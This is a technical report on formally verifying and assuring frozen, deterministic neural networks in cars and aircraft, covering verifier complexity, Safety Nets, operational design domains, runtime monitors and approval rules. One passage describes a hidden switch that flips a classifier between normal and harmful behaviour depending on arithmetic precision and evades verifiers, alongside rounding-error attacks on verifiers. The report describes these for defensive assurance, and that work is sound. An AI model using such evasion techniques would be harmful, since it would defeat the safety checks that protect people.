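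Katz and colleagues also described verification as NP-complete, although *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) credits a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange with the full proof. NP-complete means, roughly, that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network.

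The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a", and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". Combining such units gives a network that outputs 1 only if its input solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and decades of work have not produced a method that can do so.

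This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. The ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. By 2025, the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify.

### A proof covers one set of weights

Changing a single weight can make a proved property false. If retraining turned the small example into y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−1.6x), then y would reach 1.6 at x = −1 and exceed the limit of 1.5. The original proof would still be correct for the old network, but it would not apply to the new one.

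If a network kept learning in the car, its maker would need a new proof after every change. Freezing the network lets the maker run a proof that takes days to compute and rely on it for every car with those weights. Hardwiring the weights does not make the proof any stronger, because a proof about replaceable weights also holds until the maker replaces them.

### A proof also depends on how the computer rounds

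Most verifiers model a network using exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds after almost every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a proof false in practice. They used the verifier MIPVerify and small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs.

Researchers first darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that small variations would not change the network's label for it. Next, they found the permitted variation that came closest to changing the label. They then repeatedly made random changes of up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range until rounding errors made the network misclassify the image. The verifier had supposedly proved that no such image existed. Different routines for the same calculation made different rounding errors, so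 the researchers had to search separately for each routine.

The darkened images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures around unaltered test images. In Jia and Rinard's attack, the scores were almost tied before rounding. A maker could guard against this by requiring the verifier to prove that the scores differ by more than any possible rounding error, but the maker would first have to know how large that error can be.

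A dishonest supplier can make a network behave very differently at different arithmetic precisions. Szász and colleagues used the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They gave a digit classifier an extra unit that calculates this sum, and used the result to switch the classifier between normal and harmful behaviour. It was right 98.11 percent of the time at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

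Another switch from Szász and colleagues responded to the order of addition. With the same software on a GPU, the network with this switch scored 0.11 percent when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten. They tried ten verifier configurations on the altered networks, and none detected the switch that depended on precision. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a switch, but a carmaker that buys a network from a supplier may want to rule one out.

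Determinism helps here if every car adds the numbers in one known order, because the verifier can then use the same order, precision and rounding, and its bounds will hold for the network in the car. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is itself NP-hard. Verification also requires knowing how the chip calculates, so a chip maker that keeps its design secret could leave customers unable to prove much about the chip, even if it is deterministic.

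The competition's organisers ran into the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a rule on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples, so they counted fewer proofs as correct: 12 fewer by the tool NeuralSAT, 18 fewer by CORA and 19 fewer by NNV.

In the 2026 contest, the organizers checked every counterexample with the same fixed software versions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say this makes the verdicts reproducible, but that borderline ones still depend on the software chosen. For a carmaker, the obvious choice is the hardware and software in its cars.

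### Proofs about whole-number networks

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point errors by using networks that calculate in whole numbers. Engineers then have to verify the whole-number version itself, because a property can hold for the original network and fail after its weights are rounded, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

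They also proved that verifying the exact, bit-by-bit behaviour of such networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems, so whole-number networks seemed fundamentally harder to verify.

Alsmann and colleagues show that this reading is too broad. The higher difficulty arises only if the property refers to individual bits and the verifier receives the original network with a separate instruction specifying how many bits to use. That instruction can be short, since ten digits are enough to specify billions of bits. If the network has already been rounded, as it would be in a car, verification is NP-complete, the same as for exact numbers. This is because a counterexample is a short list of whole numbers, which anyone can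 check by running the network once.

Whole-number networks can still be harder to verify in practice. The fastest verification methods rely on the straight lines of a ReLU unit, which rounding turns into a staircase of many small steps. In 2020, tools for whole-number networks could handle only much smaller networks than other verification tools could. Henzinger and colleagues made verification up to a thousand times faster, but mainly for small image classifiers.

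### A collision-avoidance system checked at every point

Engineers can get a much stronger guarantee if they already know the right answer for every input that matters. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, examines such a case using simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system in today's airliners.

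ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that engineers calculate in advance. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB. Small neural networks can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but they get some entries wrong.

A Safety Net corrects those errors. Engineers train the networks on the whole table, then compare their output with the table at every point. Wherever a network is wrong, they store the correct advice in a second, smaller table. In flight, the computer checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

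| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Points checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

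These rates imply about 7,500 corrections for the horizontal system and 810,000 for the vertical one. With these corrections, both systems match their tables at every point. The study estimates that a more compact file format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

Developers normally keep some examples out of training to see whether a network generalises, but here they train on all of them because they want the network to memorise the table. A less accurate network needs more corrections and more memory, but the finished system gives the same advice at every point.

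The method depends on both freezing and determinism. A retrained network would make different mistakes, so engineers would have to build a new list of corrections. If the aircraft's computer rounded differently from the one in the laboratory, the network could also rank two nearly tied pieces of advice in a different order at a point that has no correction. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the network moves from the development computer to the operational one.

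Engineers could confirm this by repeating the whole check on the aircraft's computer. In the study, each decision took 20 microseconds for the horizontal system and 46 for the vertical one on an ordinary workstation processor. At those speeds, checking every point would take about 43 seconds and 28 minutes, respectively. An aircraft's computer is probably slower, but the check would still be practical.

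The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft are usually somewhere between them, so the Safety Net moves each input to the nearest point. In the horizontal system's table, bearings are 9 degrees apart and distances at long range are 8,000 feet apart, so the Safety Net would treat an aircraft 45,000 feet away as if it were 48,000 feet away. The original system interpolates between points, so its advice there may differ from the Safety Net's. In 2021, Damour and colleagues used verifiers to prove agreement across whole regions rather than at single points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

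The table is also the specification. If it contains bad advice, the Safety Net will reproduce that advice, so engineers need separate evidence that the table is right.

Both example systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 220 km/h). By the study's estimate, a comparable table for the full system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, instead of 53,792. A pedestrian detector can't be checked this way at all, because no table could list every possible image, let alone the correct answer for each.

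### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers who have no complete table must rely on verifiers, and VNN-COMP provides the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. The organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Whoever proposes a set of questions also sets the time limit for each question, and the limits can total up to six hours per set. The table shows some of the tasks from 2025. The times are limits rather than measured run times, because speed does not affect the score for a correct answer.

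| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | About 4,000 | All inputs in a box around a sentence and its rewordings get the right class | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
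| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to a set amount, from 1 to 15 levels | 480 seconds |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label stays the same under small changes | 100 seconds |

The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions about it ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. If only one pixel can change, most units may keep the same sign, which leaves the verifier few separate cases to check.

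These figures describe the questions, and the tools did not answer all of them. The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 questions in the main part of the contest, which did not include VGG16, the transformers or the traffic signs. It proved the property in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,082. The 42 percent with counterexamples is not a failure rate for real networks, because the organisers included some questions they knew had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, ahead of 12 other tools.

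Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify because they multiply intermediate results together as well as adding them. The 2026 contest still included a set of transformer questions from 2023. Its two networks have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. They sort ordinary images into ten categories and get only about 60 percent right. Llama 3.1 8B, the language model in Taalas's chip, has about 100,000 times as many weights.

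An assessor also has to trust the verifier, a complicated program that may contain bugs. To catch such bugs, the contest includes networks with hidden counterexamples, for which any claim to have proved the property must be wrong. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

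### No formula for a pedestrian

Even if verifiers were fast enough for any network, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. This is manageable for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed. A requirement like "if the other aircraft is beyond a set distance, report clear of conflict" translates directly into a formula.

A pedestrian detector receives pixel values, and no known formula picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, and engineers train networks for this task because they cannot write one.

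Researchers get around the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. One set of questions in the 2025 contest used a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector. The verifier had to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object with enough confidence after any small change to a given image. This is close to what a carmaker needs, but each proof covers only one image and small changes to it.

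Those surroundings can be very small. Another set of questions concerned a camera moving around a room by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Proving robustness to small changes is not enough, as the road worker's strips show. Suppose engineers prove that the detector is robust around a picture of her in plain dark clothes, with ε at 1/255. Reflective strips might brighten some pixels by 200 levels out of 255, so the proof would not cover a picture of her wearing them.

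Engineers could raise ε to 200/255, but then the set would contain images in which every pixel had changed that much. Many would no longer show a person, and some might show an empty road. Any good detector should change its answer for those images, so the property would be false for it. Engineers want a set that contains every change of clothing but no change that removes the person, and a limit on pixel values cannot describe such a set.

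Some researchers describe the set with a second neural network that generates images. In one example from the contest, the generator takes five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for other features of the scene, and produces the view from a car. Another network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

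This replaces thousands of pixel values with five meaningful inputs, and it can cover changes far larger than one brightness level. But the proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images included nobody in reflective clothing, it may never produce a picture of the road worker, and the proof would not cover her. Engineers would have to show by other means that the generator covers what cars encounter, which again raises the question of whether the training data were representative.

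Faster computers and better algorithms will let verifiers handle larger networks, but they will not remove the other obstacle, the lack of a definition of a pedestrian. A perfect image generator would provide something close to a definition, but the verifier would then have to analyse the generator as well as the detector, which would take longer.

Proofs are therefore most useful for networks whose inputs are physical quantities. The contest includes small networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 weights, that certify whether a controller keeps a machine within safe limits. Their inputs are two to six numbers that describe the machine's state, and the verifier has to check every state within set bounds, not just those close to a few examples. This approach might also suit the network that estimates a motor's angle from currents and voltages, if engineers have a reliable model of the motor to compare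 it with.

Engineers could apply the same approach to a small network that decides when a car should brake. If its inputs are the car's speed and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, they can try to prove that it always brakes in time. The proof would assume that the detector has found the pedestrian, so it would not cover the case of the road worker.

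## Whether an operating domain can be stated for a generative model

If engineers cannot prove that a car will detect every pedestrian, they have to argue that they tested it in the conditions it will meet. Those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers have an established way of writing an ODD for a vehicle, but specifying which inputs a neural network inside the vehicle can handle is harder. Doing so for a generative model is harder still, because the model may accept any sentence or scene and can produce more outputs than anyone could list.

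### How engineers write an ODD for a vehicle

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for automated driving, sorts operating conditions into three groups. The table shows how a maker might fill them in for the car that missed the road worker.

| Group | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces | City streets with marked lanes, no roundabouts |
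| Environmental conditions | Weather, dust and smoke, light, data connection | Daylight or street lighting, rain up to 5 mm an hour, no snow |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the car itself | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, own speed up to 50 km/h |

An entry can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, for example by lowering the speed limit to 30 km/h in rain. These dependencies are the hardest part to write. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) states that some are almost impossible to define beforehand, especially those involving something as complex as the weather.

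An ODD also leaves out how people behave. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, made this point in a proposed correction to draft UN guidance on automated driving, according to the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A pedestrian who waits at the kerb and one who runs out from behind a van can therefore be in the same ODD.

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a car meets where it is deployed. It therefore expects the car to have a fallback, such as stopping safely, for when it leaves its ODD.

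### The same conditions can produce very different images

The ODD in the table describes streets, but the detector receives pixels. Two pictures can match on every line of the ODD and still look very different to a network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three sets of inputs that are easy to confuse:

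- inputs that fit the ODD
- inputs that resemble the training data
- inputs that the network gets right

The picture of the road worker fits the ODD, but it probably doesn't resemble the training data, and the network gets it wrong.

Dario and colleagues studied a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Its ODD sets ranges for the aircraft's position and angles, and requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used fell within those ranges. The researchers discarded the rest, trained the network and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways.

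The network made an error on 20.2 percent of the test images, some of which were outside the ODD. The published figures imply that the error rate inside the ODD was 19.6 percent. Although the test was strict about how precisely the network had to locate the runway, and the ODD check covered only position and angles, knowing that an image had passed the check was almost no help in predicting whether the network would get it right.

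They then degraded the test images without changing the recorded positions and angles. The ODD does not mention camera noise or poor focus, so the degradation did not move any image outside it. The network made errors on 81.6 percent of images with the strongest noise and 61.6 percent with the strongest blur.

Engineers can narrow this gap by writing a second ODD for the network. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) starts with an ODD for the whole system and refines it into one for the network and its associated processing. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) extends this refinement to requirements for the training data. For the runway detector, such requirements might include limits on blur and noise. They would not cover a property that nobody thought to list, such as the reflectivity of clothing.

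A complete list is realistic if the network has few inputs. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals, for a total of 350 numbers. Engineers can set a range for each parameter and narrow it where they have too little data or the network performs badly. If an input falls outside the ODD, the system marks the estimate as invalid.

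Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead of asking experts to write it. Their method gives a new set of conditions x a score for its closeness to each recorded set, from almost 0 (far away) to 1 (identical), and combines the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If x scores 0.5 for one record, 0.4 for another and almost 0 for the rest, α(x) is about 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The conditions count as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The method is deterministic, so an assessor with the same data and settings can reproduce the ODD exactly. But the method can use only recorded parameters.

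### Detecting inputs outside the domain

A car can use its fallback only if it detects that it has left its domain. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for the runway detector. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles against the ODD. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The third compares values inside the network with those from cases where its output was correct. The table gives the results as shares of all test images, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

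| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors, mainly because they rejected 41 percent of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

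The monitors were deliberately simple and worked better on obvious changes. The image monitor rejected every picture with medium or strong noise. It would probably accept the picture of the road worker, because reflective strips hardly change a picture's overall brightness.

A larger model might recognise more. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 2,320 pictures of 232 conditions, from worn road markings to hail. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 73 percent. They consider this too low for a car to rely on alone, but consider the models useful in offline work where people can catch mistakes. Newer models would probably do better.

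A learned monitor also needs its own safety evidence. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method partly because each would need another ODD. Freezing the network helps because a monitor that reads values inside it is matched to one set of weights, and engineers would have to refit and retest the monitor after retraining. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detecting unfamiliar inputs can itself be a reason to retrain the network and its monitor, and to revise the safety case and the ODD.

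### What a generative model adds

The pedestrian detector takes an image of a fixed size and returns a list of boxes, but a generative model's inputs and outputs can be much less restricted. The table shows how far freezing and determinism help with five properties of a generative model.

| Property | What freezing or determinism does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended input | Nothing | People can say anything, and a road can look like anything |
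| Too many possible outputs to list | Determinism gives one output for each input | Nobody can check the outputs for all inputs |
| Dependence on earlier context | Determinism gives the same output for the same complete history | There are too many possible histories to test |
| Random sampling | Determinism removes unrepeatable variation | The repeatable output may be wrong |
| Broad pretraining | Freezing stops further learning | Nobody may know what the training data covered |

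A model that chooses each word from 100,000 candidates could write 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 words. Context multiplies the possible inputs in the same way, because the right response to a passenger who says "carry on" may depend on something they said ten minutes earlier.

The maker's instructions are also part of the context. Ünal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same pictures with different written instructions, and the share of conditions it recognised ranged from 22 to 73 percent. Freezing the weights therefore does not fix the system's behaviour if the maker keeps editing the instructions.

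Pretraining is the hardest property to deal with. Many developers start with a general model that another company trained on text and images, then adapt it to driving. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the adapted model may inherit a tendency to report objects that aren't there or to misread traffic. The model could then brake for nothing or miss a pedestrian. The developer may be unable to find out whether the original data included anyone in reflective clothing at night.

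### Whether the surrounding system can impose a domain

One response is that the rest of the system can impose a domain, so engineers don't need to know what the training data covered. The system can switch the model off except on certain streets or in certain weather, filter the model's inputs and ignore any output that isn't on an approved list. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* makes system designers responsible for ensuring that a system operates only within its operational design domain (ODD).

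The objection is that keeping a model within certain conditions does not make it competent under those conditions. If nobody has measured what its training covered, engineers don't know where its weaknesses are or which tests would find them. The runway experiment supports this objection, since the network was almost as unreliable inside the ODD as it was overall.

Restricting a model's outputs is more effective than restricting its operating conditions, because it limits the harm a wrong answer can do. How much the surrounding system can help therefore depends on what the model's output controls.

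### Creating test scenes offline

A model that only creates test scenes never runs in the car, so its maker needs to show that the scenes are realistic and cover cases that other tests miss, not that the model works throughout the car's operational design domain (ODD). Reviewers can inspect the scenes, and engineers can compare the car's behaviour in them with its behaviour on a test track.

According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to generate synthetic edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model, but does not specify a method. A generative model could put reflective clothing on pedestrians in thousands of street scenes. Random sampling adds useful variety to these scenes, and engineers can repeat a test exactly by saving the scene.

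The main risk is false confidence, which can arise if a generator of the kind used in verification never produces anyone in reflective clothing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, so the tests must at least cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Engineers can check the generated scenes against a list of those scenarios, but the list may also have gaps.

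### Proposing actions to other software

A model can also output a proposed path or action, which ordinary software then accepts or rejects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says practical driving systems will probably need something like this to constrain or monitor a learned planner.

The maker must then show that the software blocks unsafe proposals throughout the ODD, and that it always has a safe action to use instead. This can be much easier than showing that every proposal is safe. But the software needs reliable information. If its only data on pedestrians comes from the detector that missed the road worker, it may approve a path that would hit her.

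### A forklift that takes spoken commands

Suppose a warehouse wants its drivers to be able to control a forklift by voice. A language model interprets what the driver says and picks a command from a closed list:

- drive to one of 40 bays
- raise the forks to one of five heights
- lower the forks
- sound the horn
- stop

That makes 48 commands. An ordinary program carries them out and ignores anything else the model writes. It also checks whether the forklift is moving, whether its forks are raised and whether a laser scanner has detected anything nearby. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible states, so there are 384 combinations of command and state. Engineers can decide the right response to each combination and test all 384. For example, the program should refuse to raise the forks while the forklift is moving.

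The list of possible actions is therefore complete, whatever data the model was pretrained on. It stays complete even if the model samples at random or the supplier replaces the model.

Engineers can't list every sentence a driver might say, but they can restrict the conditions of use. The ODD might specify one warehouse, trained drivers with headsets, two languages and a maximum noise level. The program can also clear the model's memory after each command, so that earlier conversation cannot affect its response to the next one. Drivers would then be unable to use commands that depend on earlier ones, such as "take it back to where it was".

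The remaining danger is a permitted command that the driver did not give. If the driver says "don't lower it yet" and the model picks "lower the forks", the program may accept the command, and determinism wouldn't prevent this.

Engineers can measure how often this happens. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one command in 10,000 leads to a dangerous misunderstanding, they need about 30,000 independent, representative commands with no such misunderstanding. A warehouse where drivers give 500 commands a day could record that many in 60 days while people still operate the forklift by hand. The result holds only while the model, its instructions, the speech software and the conditions of use stay the same.

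Some protection should not depend on the model. Ignoring an unclear command is usually safe, but not if the command was "stop", so the forklift needs a stop button that works without the language model. The laser scanner should also be able to stop the forklift by itself. It measures the distance to an obstacle, so it doesn't need to recognise the obstacle as a person.

### Driving end to end

In end-to-end driving, one model does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding how the car should move. If no other software limits its output, the maker has to show that the model itself drives safely throughout the operational design domain (ODD). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that the public evidence is mostly benchmark results, and that formal verification of such models is much less developed.

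In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) have begun to build a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes images and language and produces driving actions. They listed nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and considered what could happen in each if SimLingo obeyed a dangerous instruction. They then created two reusable arguments, one that the model rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would be useless.

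The safety case applies to SimLingo in a simulator, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions for future work. The nine situations also describe what the car is doing but not what its camera sees. For example, a car described as slowing down may be approaching either a red light or a road worker in reflective clothing. The same two arguments would be easier to support for the forklift, because engineers can test every combination of command and state.

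Another approach is to monitor what the car does. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, argue that an unusual scene is not necessarily a problem, because the car may respond to it correctly. Their monitor shows a vision-language model the start of a video, asks what the car should do and compares the answer with what the car did.

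They tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips of unusual scenes. The reported rates imply that the car acted wrongly in 110 clips and correctly in the other 125. The monitor caught 85 of the 110 wrong actions and raised 15 false alarms. A simpler version that judged the video in one step caught 59 and raised 9 false alarms. If the first version checked a real car every ten seconds with the same false-alarm rate, it would raise about 43 false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving should be easier to judge than these scenes, but the monitor would still have to improve greatly before it could stop a car by itself.

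Japan's economy ministry, METI, also regards the evidence as incomplete. It says in *E2Eに係る安全性評価方法の確立事業* (2026), its plan for a project to develop safety evaluation methods for end-to-end driving, that no established method exists, partly because nobody can see the basis for the AI's decisions. The ministry therefore considers statistical evidence from driving tests necessary.

In October 2026, Japan took the issue to the UN working group on automated driving in a paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wrote that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but raised concerns that their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Deterministic inference would make behaviour easier to reproduce, but it would not make the model's reasoning visible.

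Japan's paper proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the regulations where necessary. The group had already listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs as a topic for future work. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance for judging how well a maker's tests cover the conditions a car will encounter. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, assessors could consider the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, because none is sufficient by itself.

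## What vehicle standards and approval rules ask of a fixed or changed network

A carmaker can choose whether to follow a technical standard, but it must meet regulations before selling a car. A frozen, deterministic network makes some of the work required by both easier. The carmaker still has to show that the network is good enough and plan what to do if it later turns out not to be.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

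ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, is voluntary. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO publishes sooner than a full international standard and with a narrower consensus. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to a network that finds stop signs in camera images.

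The engineers start with the whole car and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs it will pass, they get an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The car takes many images of each sign as it approaches, so they then work out how many of those images the network must get right, and from how far away, given the car's speed and its braking on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

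- If there is a stop sign on the car's path within 80 metres, the network detects it in 95 percent of frames.
- If there is no stop sign, the network correctly reports none with a probability above 99 percent per frame.
- The system places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second would produce 173 frames in that time, and a network required to get 95 percent of them right could miss eight. Eight scattered misses would hardly matter. But a network would also get 95 percent of frames right overall if it detected 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth, perhaps because a branch half covers it. A frozen network would probably miss that sign every time the car passed. The maker therefore needs to apply the requirement to each sign, or to each kind of difficult sign, as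 well as to the average.

The second requirement would allow a false detection about every three seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. Hawkins leaves the car's decision software to determine when there is enough evidence to act.

The engineers also define the network's inputs. They describe the streets with an ODD in the ISO 34503 format, and the data by properties such as image size and resolution. A program can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network, and the car can then enter a safe state. If the network meets its requirements only for some inputs, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole car, who can add protection elsewhere.

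ISO sets out a separate life cycle for training and test data. Developers analyse what could go wrong with a dataset, write requirements for it, build it, check it and maintain it. They test the network by itself and then as part of the larger system, in simulation and physically.

Freezing the network means that the results of all this work still apply to the version that goes into the car. Determinism helps engineers meet another requirement, to identify differences between the development computer and the car's computer and evaluate whether they affect safety. If both computers give identical outputs on a large set of recordings, the engineers have strong evidence that the change of computer does not matter.

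Neither freezing the network nor making it deterministic helps with most of the worked example. Hawkins assumes that engineers deal with hardware faults and ordinary programming errors separately, under ISO 26262, and concentrates on functional insufficiencies, which are the errors that a frozen network repeats.

### What the standards ask after the sale

The operation clause of ISO/PAS 8800 includes collecting data from the field and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. A manufacturer that finds a new risk evaluates it and chooses countermeasures. Retraining has a separate subclause, so it appears to be one of several possible responses. A frozen network still needs periodic re-evaluation because the streets around the vehicle change.

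According to Hawkins, one design requirement is that developers identify architectural measures to reduce the effect of insufficiencies found after deployment. This matters especially for a hardwired network, because the developer would have to identify these measures before the chip is manufactured, for blind spots that nobody has found yet. The maker of a hardwired detector might add a radar that does not depend on the detector, or leave room for a small updatable network beside the permanent one.

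UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also voluntary. It calls for a safety case that covers the whole vehicle throughout its life, and leaves the choice of technology to the maker. It also calls for the maker to track measurements that could disprove a claim in the safety case. If the network is frozen, those measurements all describe the same version. If they contradict the claim, the maker has to change the system or drop the claim. The UN's working group on AI in vehicles lists UL 4600 among its references, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

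### UN guidance on retraining

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, approve vehicles under UN Regulations. WP.29, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes these rules and adopted its first guidance on AI in June 2024. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) is not binding by itself. Under this guidance, makers should validate AI systems before deployment, and software updates should not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". The drafters first called the document a resolution, then renamed it guidance because it was not yet mature enough. Canada and the European Commission thought it did not need endorsement.

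A significant change to a neural network is hard to define. Retraining may alter every weight without changing the approval test results. It may also improve average performance while introducing a rare but dangerous new error. An authority that looked only at test scores might call both changes insignificant.

The working group on AI is drafting a fuller document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft, networks in regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must verify, validate and reassess before installing it under the UN's rules on software updates. The draft therefore treats freezing as normal practice, so a maker would gain no special credit for it.

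The April 2026 version of the group's catalogue lists 23 risks, including opaque behaviour, tampering with training data, gaps in testing, and conditions that change after release. Freezing a network does not remove any of these four.

### How an update passes through UN Regulation No. 156

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets binding rules on updates to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles "that permit software updates". Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the maker must show that it has a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years.

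Suppose the maker has retrained the pedestrian detector to recognise people in reflective clothing. It must then do the following:

1. Identify the old and new software exactly, and record data that can confirm the files are intact.
2. Identify the cars that should receive the update, and check that it is compatible with their hardware and other software.
3. Find out which other systems in the car depend on the detector.
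4. Assess whether the update affects a type-approved system, adds or changes a function, or affects anything else the car needs to operate safely.
5. Take the update to the approval authority if it affects an approval. The authority may decide that the approval still holds, extend it, or ask for more tests.
6. Verify and validate the new software, and protect it from tampering.
7. Inform the car's user and install the update safely. If a wireless installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.
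8. Keep records of what changed, why, and which cars were the targets.

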